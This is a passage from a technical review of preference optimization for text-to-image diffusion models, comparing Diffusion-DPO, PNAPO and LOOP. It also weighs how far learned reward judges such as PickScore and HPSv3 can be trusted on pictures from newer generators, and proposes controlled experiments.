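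| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 | 0.66 |
| | PNAPO | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 | 0.69 |

PNAPO was also much cheaper to train, at 35 GPU hours for FLUX against 422 for Diffusion-DPO, and 21 against 250 for SD3 Medium. (These are training hours, so making the 40,000 pictures for each target presumably comes on top.)

HPS v2.1 chose the winners, which may inflate the HPS gains, though not by much, since FLUX still reached an HPS of 31.49 when PickScore chose them instead. The human evidence is weaker. Ten people each compared 20 pairs of pictures and preferred PNAPO's picture 72% of the time for visual appeal, 56% overall and 52% for faithfulness to the prompt. With 200 judgements, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so only the result for visual appeal is clear.

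Stored noise accounts for part of the improvement. PNAPO also varies $\beta$, lowering it for pairs with nearly equal scores and halving it as training goes on. On FLUX, stored noise alone raised HPS by 0.24 over Diffusion-DPO, the variable $\beta$ alone by 0.12, and both together by 0.87. Most of the extra gain came from weighting pairs by the difference in score, which would also work with pictures from any other source if a reward model scored them.

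The ablation implies that the Diffusion-DPO baseline trained on the same pictures as PNAPO. If so, plain Diffusion-DPO achieved little even with the target model's own pictures, raising FLUX's PickScore by only 0.02 and SD3 Medium's by 0.06. Chen and colleagues raised SD3.5 Medium's PickScore by 0.28 with plain Diffusion-DPO on the old Pick-a-Pic pairs. The models, labels, prompts and settings all differ, so this comparison doesn't show that old pictures are better. But if a model's own pictures had a large advantage under plain Diffusion-DPO, one would expect larger gains from them here.

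### Fresh pictures throughout training

A researcher can keep the data on-policy by making new pairs as the target changes. VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), part of the documentation for an open-source training library, gives a recipe for this kind of online DPO, with the image generator Qwen-Image as the example:

1. The current target makes 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them. In the example, it checks whether the picture contains the right written text.
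3. The highest-scoring picture becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
4. The trainer adds the same random noise to both, computes the Diffusion-DPO loss and updates the target.
5. The updated target makes the next set of pictures.

Making one pair takes 560 passes through the network (16 pictures at 35 steps each), while PNAPO takes 100. Using the best and worst of 16 pictures widens the gap between their scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with about 1.1 for two random pictures. But the top picture is also the one whose score the reward model is most likely to have overestimated.

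VeRL-Omni uses new random noise in step 4, although the target has just made both pictures and their original noise would be easy to keep. Given PNAPO's results, keeping it might help. The documentation gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much fresh pictures help in practice.

Online reinforcement learning also uses fresh samples but doesn't need pairs. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called LOOP. The target makes several pictures for a prompt, and LOOP compares each picture's reward with the average of the others. If four pictures get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the best is 0.53 above the average of the others, so training makes the denoising steps that led to it more likely. The worst is 0.53 below, so its steps become less likely. The two in the middle equal the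 average of the others, so they have no effect.

LOOP reuses each set of pictures for more than one update and corrects for the change in the target with importance sampling. It can compute the importance weights for each denoising step because it has a record of the steps that the earlier version of the target took to make each picture. Importance-sampled DPO had only a rough proxy for these weights.

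Training on fresh samples takes a lot of memory and compute. This kind of training usually keeps the current version of the model being trained, an earlier version and the reward model in memory together, and LOOP generates several images for every prompt. People can't judge images that quickly, so the method depends on a reward model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that online methods can explore beyond what stored pairs cover, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' proof. But Gupta and colleagues did not compare LOOP with DPO, and they leave controlled comparisons to future work. Even if LOOP did better, it would be hard to tell whether the pictures were the reason, because the loss, the labels and the amount of computation would also differ.

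### An experiment that varies only the generator

None of these experiments compares training a model on its own pictures with training it on another model's pictures while keeping everything else equal. Lu and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for a simple version of this comparison. They had 20,000 scored pairs each from FLUX and SD3 Medium, and both models started with similar scores. Plain Diffusion-DPO works without the stored noise, so they could have trained each model on the other's pairs as well as on its own.

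Write $G_{FS}$ for the improvement in FLUX after training on SD3 Medium's pairs, and so on for the other three combinations. The advantage of own pictures, averaged over the two targets, is

$$\frac{(G_{FF} - G_{FS}) + (G_{SS} - G_{SF})}{2}$$

Suppose FLUX gains 0.9 from its own pairs and 0.6 from SD3 Medium's, while SD3 Medium gains 0.7 from its own and 0.8 from FLUX's. The average advantage of a model's own pairs is then $(0.3 - 0.1)/2 = 0.1$. In this invented case, FLUX's pairs are better for both models, and someone who tested only FLUX would have mistaken this for a large advantage of using a model's own pictures. Averaging over both models removes the effect of picture quality, as long as better pictures help both by about the same amount.

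A fuller experiment would use human judgements and would separate the generator from the quality of its pictures. With FLUX as the target, it needs four sets of pairs:

| | Good pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Made by FLUX** | FLUX with its normal settings | FLUX with too few denoising steps |
| **Made by another model** | A current generator from another developer | Dreamlike |

The experimenter would use the same prompts and resolution for all four sets. Both pictures in a pair would come from the same generator, so annotators would never choose between two models' styles. The same people would judge every set without knowing where the pictures came from, and each pair would get several votes.

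Matching the quality takes more care. The experimenter would collect separate comparisons between pictures from different sources, and adjust the sets until the two good ones were equally popular and the two poor ones were too. The votes should also be about equally decisive in each set. Otherwise one set could win because its pairs were easier to judge.

Every run would then start from FLUX's original weights and use plain Diffusion-DPO. All four sets would use random noise, because the useful stored noise exists only for FLUX's own pictures. The best $\beta$ may differ between sets, so each set needs its own search for it. People should judge the final models on new prompts, since reward models may give higher scores to the look of one source. If one trained model's true win rate against another is 52%, about 2,500 independent comparisons are needed for the 2-point difference from 50% to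 equal two standard errors.

If the generator matters apart from picture quality, FLUX should improve more from its own good pictures than from the other developer's, and more from its own poor pictures than from Dreamlike's. If only quality matters, the two good sets should do equally well, and so should the two poor ones. The poor sets are the more direct test for the Dreamlike pair. If they tie, Dreamlike's pictures are no worse for FLUX than equally bad pictures of its own.

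## Whether learned judges carry preferences to new generators

A reward model can replace human judges. PNAPO, for example, used HPS v2.1 to label each target model's own pictures. Such pairs start out with no reference mismatch.

But the judge may have the same mismatch. PickScore was trained on choices between pictures made in 2023 or earlier, none of them by FLUX. If the better pictures in Pick-a-Pic usually had stronger colours, PickScore may have learned to score strong colours highly. Training FLUX on its labels would then make FLUX's already strong colours too strong.

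Song and colleagues' coverage number also applies here, with the judge's training pictures as the source. If it is $C$, the judge's average squared error on FLUX's pictures is at most $C$ times its error on the training pictures. This bound does not limit the error on kinds of picture that no old generator made.

A judge does have one advantage over a generator trained directly on the old pairs. It starts from a network already trained on a huge range of captioned pictures, such as CLIP, which both PickScore and HPS v2 use. Such a network may recognise a sixth finger in any generator's style.

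### Accuracy on newer pictures

The usual test gives the judge pairs that people have already compared and counts how often it picks the same winner. Random guessing would score 50%. Ma and colleagues ran this test on Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and their own HPDv3. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer test set, with 1,000 expert-judged pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. It uses recent models and deliberately challenging prompts. The table adds text-to-image results on that set from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which also tested general multimodal models as judges.

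| Judge | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPS v2 | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 76.6% | 75.1% |

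HPS v2's accuracy drops from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.3% on HPDv3. Newer generators don't necessarily explain the drop, since HPS v2 does even worse on Pick-a-Pic, where all the images come from older generators. Different annotators and more closely matched pairs can evidently lower a judge's accuracy as much as newer images do.

The last column is harder to explain. HPSv3 learned from pictures by FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, yet on the newest pairs it is only 1.6 points ahead of PickScore, and 1,000 pairs are too few to be sure of a gap that small. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than two points lower on the newest set than on HPDv3, so a good enough judge can handle those pairs. But the small general model Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost ten points, which suggests that the newest pairs are also harder to judge.

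Even the best of these judges are much less accurate than people. Across the four tasks, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% for humans and 75–80% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge they tested. GPT-4o, which many researchers use as a judge, reached only 59%. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the text-to-image pairs from 75.1% to 78.9% by having it judge with explicit criteria.

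### The network and the choices it learned from

HPSv3 differs from HPS v2 in both its network and its training data. It uses Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and gives each picture a mean score $m$ and a spread $s$ instead of a single number. The predicted chance that picture 1 wins is the average of the Bradley-Terry formula over both distributions:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r_1 - r_2)\big], \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m_i, s_i)$$

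A large spread moves the prediction towards 50%, so the network can treat a pair as uncertain. This raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

Ma and colleagues trained their model on about 1.5 million pairs: 652,000 from their own new annotations, 250,000 from HPDv2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 150,000 from choices that Midjourney users had made. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and only pairs with a confidence of at least 95% went into training. Before starting, annotators had to match the verdicts of professional artists on 16 of 20 pairs.

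Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL on HPDv2 alone and CLIP on the new mixture. These runs and HPS v2, which is CLIP trained on HPDv2, complete the four combinations of model and training data. The table shows the accuracy of each on HPDv3.

| Network | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6% | 76.9% |

A much stronger network trained on the old choices barely improved, so its knowledge from earlier training did not make the old preferences transfer to the new pictures. CLIP did not improve when trained on the new choices either, but Ma and colleagues used the same training settings as for the larger network, which may not suit CLIP.

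The ten-point gain for Qwen2-VL is the best evidence that a judge needs newer data, but it doesn't show that the newer generators caused the improvement. The mixture is also larger than HPDv2, its new labels come from many people instead of one, and the test pairs come from the same annotation scheme. Most generators in the test set also appear in training. Among the newer models, only CogView4 and PixArt-Σ do not, and Ma and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the 400 pictures from each.

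### Lost accuracy and changed tastes

A judge can disagree with people about new pictures because it fails to recognise something they still value, such as a correct hand in an unfamiliar style. People's preferences may also have changed. Once every picture has correct hands, they may choose by lighting or mood. In that case, even a perfect record of tastes in 2023 would be a poor guide to which FLUX pictures people prefer.

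Disagreement among people doesn't explain the lower scores. Ma and colleagues measured 76.5% agreement among annotators on HPDv3 and 59.9% on HPDv2, yet every judge did worse on HPDv3. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* includes only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed.

Some evidence also suggests that people's tastes have not reversed. HPSv3 has the highest accuracy in the table on HPDv3 and both old test sets, so one scoring rule can fit old and new choices together. If people now disliked what they liked in 2023, fitting the new choices should have made the old ones harder to predict. A subtler change is still possible, because the network can detect older pictures and score them by different criteria.

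The instructions changed too. Pick-a-Pic users judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves, whereas the HPDv3 guidelines asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well the picture matched the text. Two groups with the same tastes could therefore judge the same pictures differently.

Separating these explanations would require the same annotators to judge old and new pairs under the same instructions. If they still preferred the same images in the old pairs, their tastes would not have changed, and a learned judge's lower accuracy on the new pairs would be a failure to generalise.

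### Pairs from a single newer generator

When a judge labels FLUX's pictures for training, both pictures in each pair come from FLUX. Most of HPDv3's new pairs compare different generators, so they represent this task poorly. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduced a dataset that represents it better. Its annotators compared pictures by Qwen-Image, a newer generator absent from HPDv3, and judged faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetic quality separately.

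The cleaning procedure removed a pair only if both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with the person's choice, which left 117,000 of 164,000 pairs for aesthetics and 95,000 of 145,000 for faithfulness. HPSv3 therefore agreed with at most 71% of the original aesthetics labels and 66% of the faithfulness labels, compared with 76.9% on HPDv3. Some of the difference probably comes from careless labels, and some from how similar one generator's pictures are to each other.

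The same procedure makes the cleaned pairs a weaker test. In every remaining pair, at least one of the two automatic judges had matched the person's choice. The new judge, also called HPSv3++, starts from a version of HPSv3 and reaches 79.1% on aesthetics and 88.1% on faithfulness. However, the filter had removed many of the cases most likely to expose errors that the new judge shares with HPSv3.

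HPSv3++ also reaches 86.7% accuracy on HPDv3, almost ten points more than HPSv3. Its accuracy was still near 77% after training on the Qwen-Image pairs, and rose in a later stage that lets the judge estimate from a picture how capable its generator is. When two pictures come from different generators, recognising the stronger generator may be enough to guess which picture won, but it would not help the judge choose between two FLUX pictures. On GenAI-Bench, another test set, accuracy rose 5.5 points to 76.3%, although *RubricRM* (2026) reports that some of that set's examples have mismatched images or wrong labels.

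### Relabelling Pick-a-Pic v2

Lu and colleagues relabelled the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore, HPS, the aesthetic score and the CLIP score in turn, and trained SD1.5 with InPO on each version. Their charts show that training on labels from PickScore, HPS or the aesthetic score raised the model's score from the same judge. The models trained on PickScore's and HPS's labels also scored higher than the one trained on human labels, while the model trained on CLIP's labels scored lower. They conclude that PickScore and HPS imitate human preferences effectively.

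The scores would probably have risen even if that conclusion were false and the human was right about every pair where PickScore disagreed. PickScore agrees with the recorded choice in 70.5% of Pick-a-Pic test pairs. If the same holds for the training pairs, about 30% of the human labels push the model's PickScore down and cancel part of the effect of the rest, leaving only about 40% of the training signal to raise it. Relabelling those pairs to match PickScore restores the other 60%.

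Relabelling may still have helped, because PickScore was trained on many users' preferences and its labels could correct some careless clicks. To test this, people would have to compare a model trained on the new labels with one trained on the old. Lu and colleagues' user study instead compared InPO on SDXL with Diffusion-DPO and the original SDXL. The pictures also stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test how well PickScore judges images from a newer generator.

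PNAPO comes closer to applying a learned judge to a new generator, because FLUX is newer than most of the pictures HPS v2.1 learned from. Training FLUX on HPS v2.1's labels modestly improved its score on GenEval, which doesn't use HPS, so the labels must have contained something useful.

### When training pursues a score

A judge that is right more often than not can still mislead a model that optimises hard against it. Write a picture's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and assume that both follow normal distributions. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. Then the judge's agreement with people on random pairs, $A$, also determines how much of a gain in score is real when someone selects high-scoring pictures:

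$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}} = \rho^2$$

About 56% of the gain is real at 77% agreement, the rate for HPSv3 on HPDv3, but only about 10% is real at 60% agreement, the rate on the newest pairs. These figures are rough because those test pairs aren't random and real errors aren't independent of quality. Training can also do worse than selection, because the score can keep rising as the model moves to pictures of lower quality.

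Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in SD3.5 Medium. They compared versions trained against learned rewards, measuring preference as the average of HPSv3 and another learned judge, UnifiedReward. That score rose, but the pictures became more uniform in style. They also warn that such training can suppress fine detail. Their charts for SD1.5 show a related problem with methods that learn from pairs, which often improved smoothness but reduced texture. Their realism measure is itself built on PickScore. It subtracts the score for a prompt starting with "CG render" from the score for the same prompt starting with "Realistic photo".

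Generators trained with different judges pick up different visual habits. Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 steps with online reinforcement learning, using ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 as the reward in separate runs. The model trained with HPS v2 often added meaningless accessories, objects the prompt didn't mention and decorative spots of light. They found much less of this with HPSv3, but they developed HPSv3 and their evidence is a set of example pictures.

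The judges were also used without any training, to choose the best of several generators and then repeatedly refine its best picture. Selecting with PickScore led to oversaturated colours. In a user study on 100 pictures, people preferred HPSv3's results to ImageReward's 87% of the time. A better judge seems to give better pictures for the same amount of selection and refinement.

A judge can pass on unwanted preferences as well as visual habits. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that fine-tuning with PickScore may produce more sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable images, even for harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues point to explicit material in Pick-a-Pic v2. Their models, which they trained directly on its pairs, occasionally made people look excessively feminine. Using a judge trained on those pairs instead of the pairs themselves would not remove this problem.

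*HPSv3++* reports that as the images grew more alike during reinforcement learning, the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while the spread of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The paper treats a larger spread as better discrimination. But HPSv3++ is trained to increase the spread, and doubling every score would double the spread without changing any rankings. A smaller spread may also be correct if the images really have become nearly the same.

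### Checking results with other evidence

Most preference methods for SD1.5 and SDXL learn from Pick-a-Pic, and PickScore learned from the same users. A higher PickScore therefore shows that the target model has learned those users' tastes, including any odd ones, but is weaker evidence of how well it matches anyone else's. The score is still somewhat informative, because training on Pick-a-Pic doesn't always raise it. SFT on the winning images lowered SDXL's PickScore. PickScore is fairer for comparing two methods trained on the same pairs than for comparing Pick-a-Pic with another dataset.

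A second judge provides limited help because judges can share training data and biases. HPSv3, for example, was trained on 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, so it isn't independent of that dataset. Ma and colleagues found that the public aesthetic predictor strongly prefers oil paintings. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture), tested whether judges share such biases. When HPS v2 chose the training pairs for FLUX.1 Fill, the resulting model came first or second in 9 of 12 evaluations by public judges. When it chose the pairs for another model, BrushNet, the result was only 4 of 12. The paper suggests that HPS v2 may share biases with many other judges.

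Averaging over thousands of prompts reduces the effect of a judge's random errors, but not of errors shared across prompts. Suppose people prefer method A's picture for 60% of prompts, and the judge matches their choice 60% of the time whichever method they prefer. The judge then scores A higher for 52% of prompts, since $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. With the 3,200 HPDv2 test prompts, that is enough to suggest the right order. But if the judge overrates the strong colours that method B produces by enough to rank B first, adding prompts makes that wrong ranking look more certain.

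Judges can rank generators better than they rank single pairs. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the rank correlation with human preferences was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2 and 0.81 for PickScore. But those generators range from Stable Diffusion 2 to FLUX.1-dev, which differ much more than two versions of one target model trained by different methods usually do. HPS v2 also gave the same score to FLUX.1-dev and two other generators.

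Some researchers also used people or tests that don't predict preferences, which makes it possible to compare the rankings.

| Comparison | Preference judges | Other evidence | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InPO and Diffusion-DPO on SDXL | InPO wins 59% (PickScore) and 66% (HPS) | 16 people preferred InPO | Yes |
| Poly-DPO and Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5 | Poly-DPO gains more on PickScore, HPS and ImageReward | GenEval: 49.9 against 43.0 | Yes |
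| PNAPO and Diffusion-DPO on FLUX.1-dev | PickScore: 23.19 against 22.97 | GenEval: 0.69 against 0.66 | Yes |
| Diffusion-DPO and MaPO on SDXL | Against the original SDXL, Diffusion-DPO wins 73% and MaPO 54% (PickScore) | Imgsys votes: MaPO 7th, Diffusion-DPO 20th | No |
| SD3.5 Medium after and before Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 | PickScore: 22.70 against 22.42 | DeQA, a score for technical quality: 3.96 against 4.09 | No |

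The agreement with GenEval is reassuring about faithfulness to the prompt, but GenEval can't detect uniform styles or lost texture. The MaPO result is more worrying, because Diffusion-DPO scored well above the original SDXL on PickScore but visitors to Imgsys ranked it slightly below. This shows that a model can clearly win on PickScore without the public preferring it, though it doesn't prove PickScore wrong, since Imgsys voters were anonymous and wrote different prompts.

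A researcher could check PickScore before using it to judge FLUX's pictures. Several people would compare a few hundred pairs of these pictures, and the researcher would count how often PickScore chose the majority's winner. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 75%. The researcher would need to repeat the check during training, because a judge that works for FLUX's original pictures may fail on the ones FLUX makes after learning from the judge's scores.
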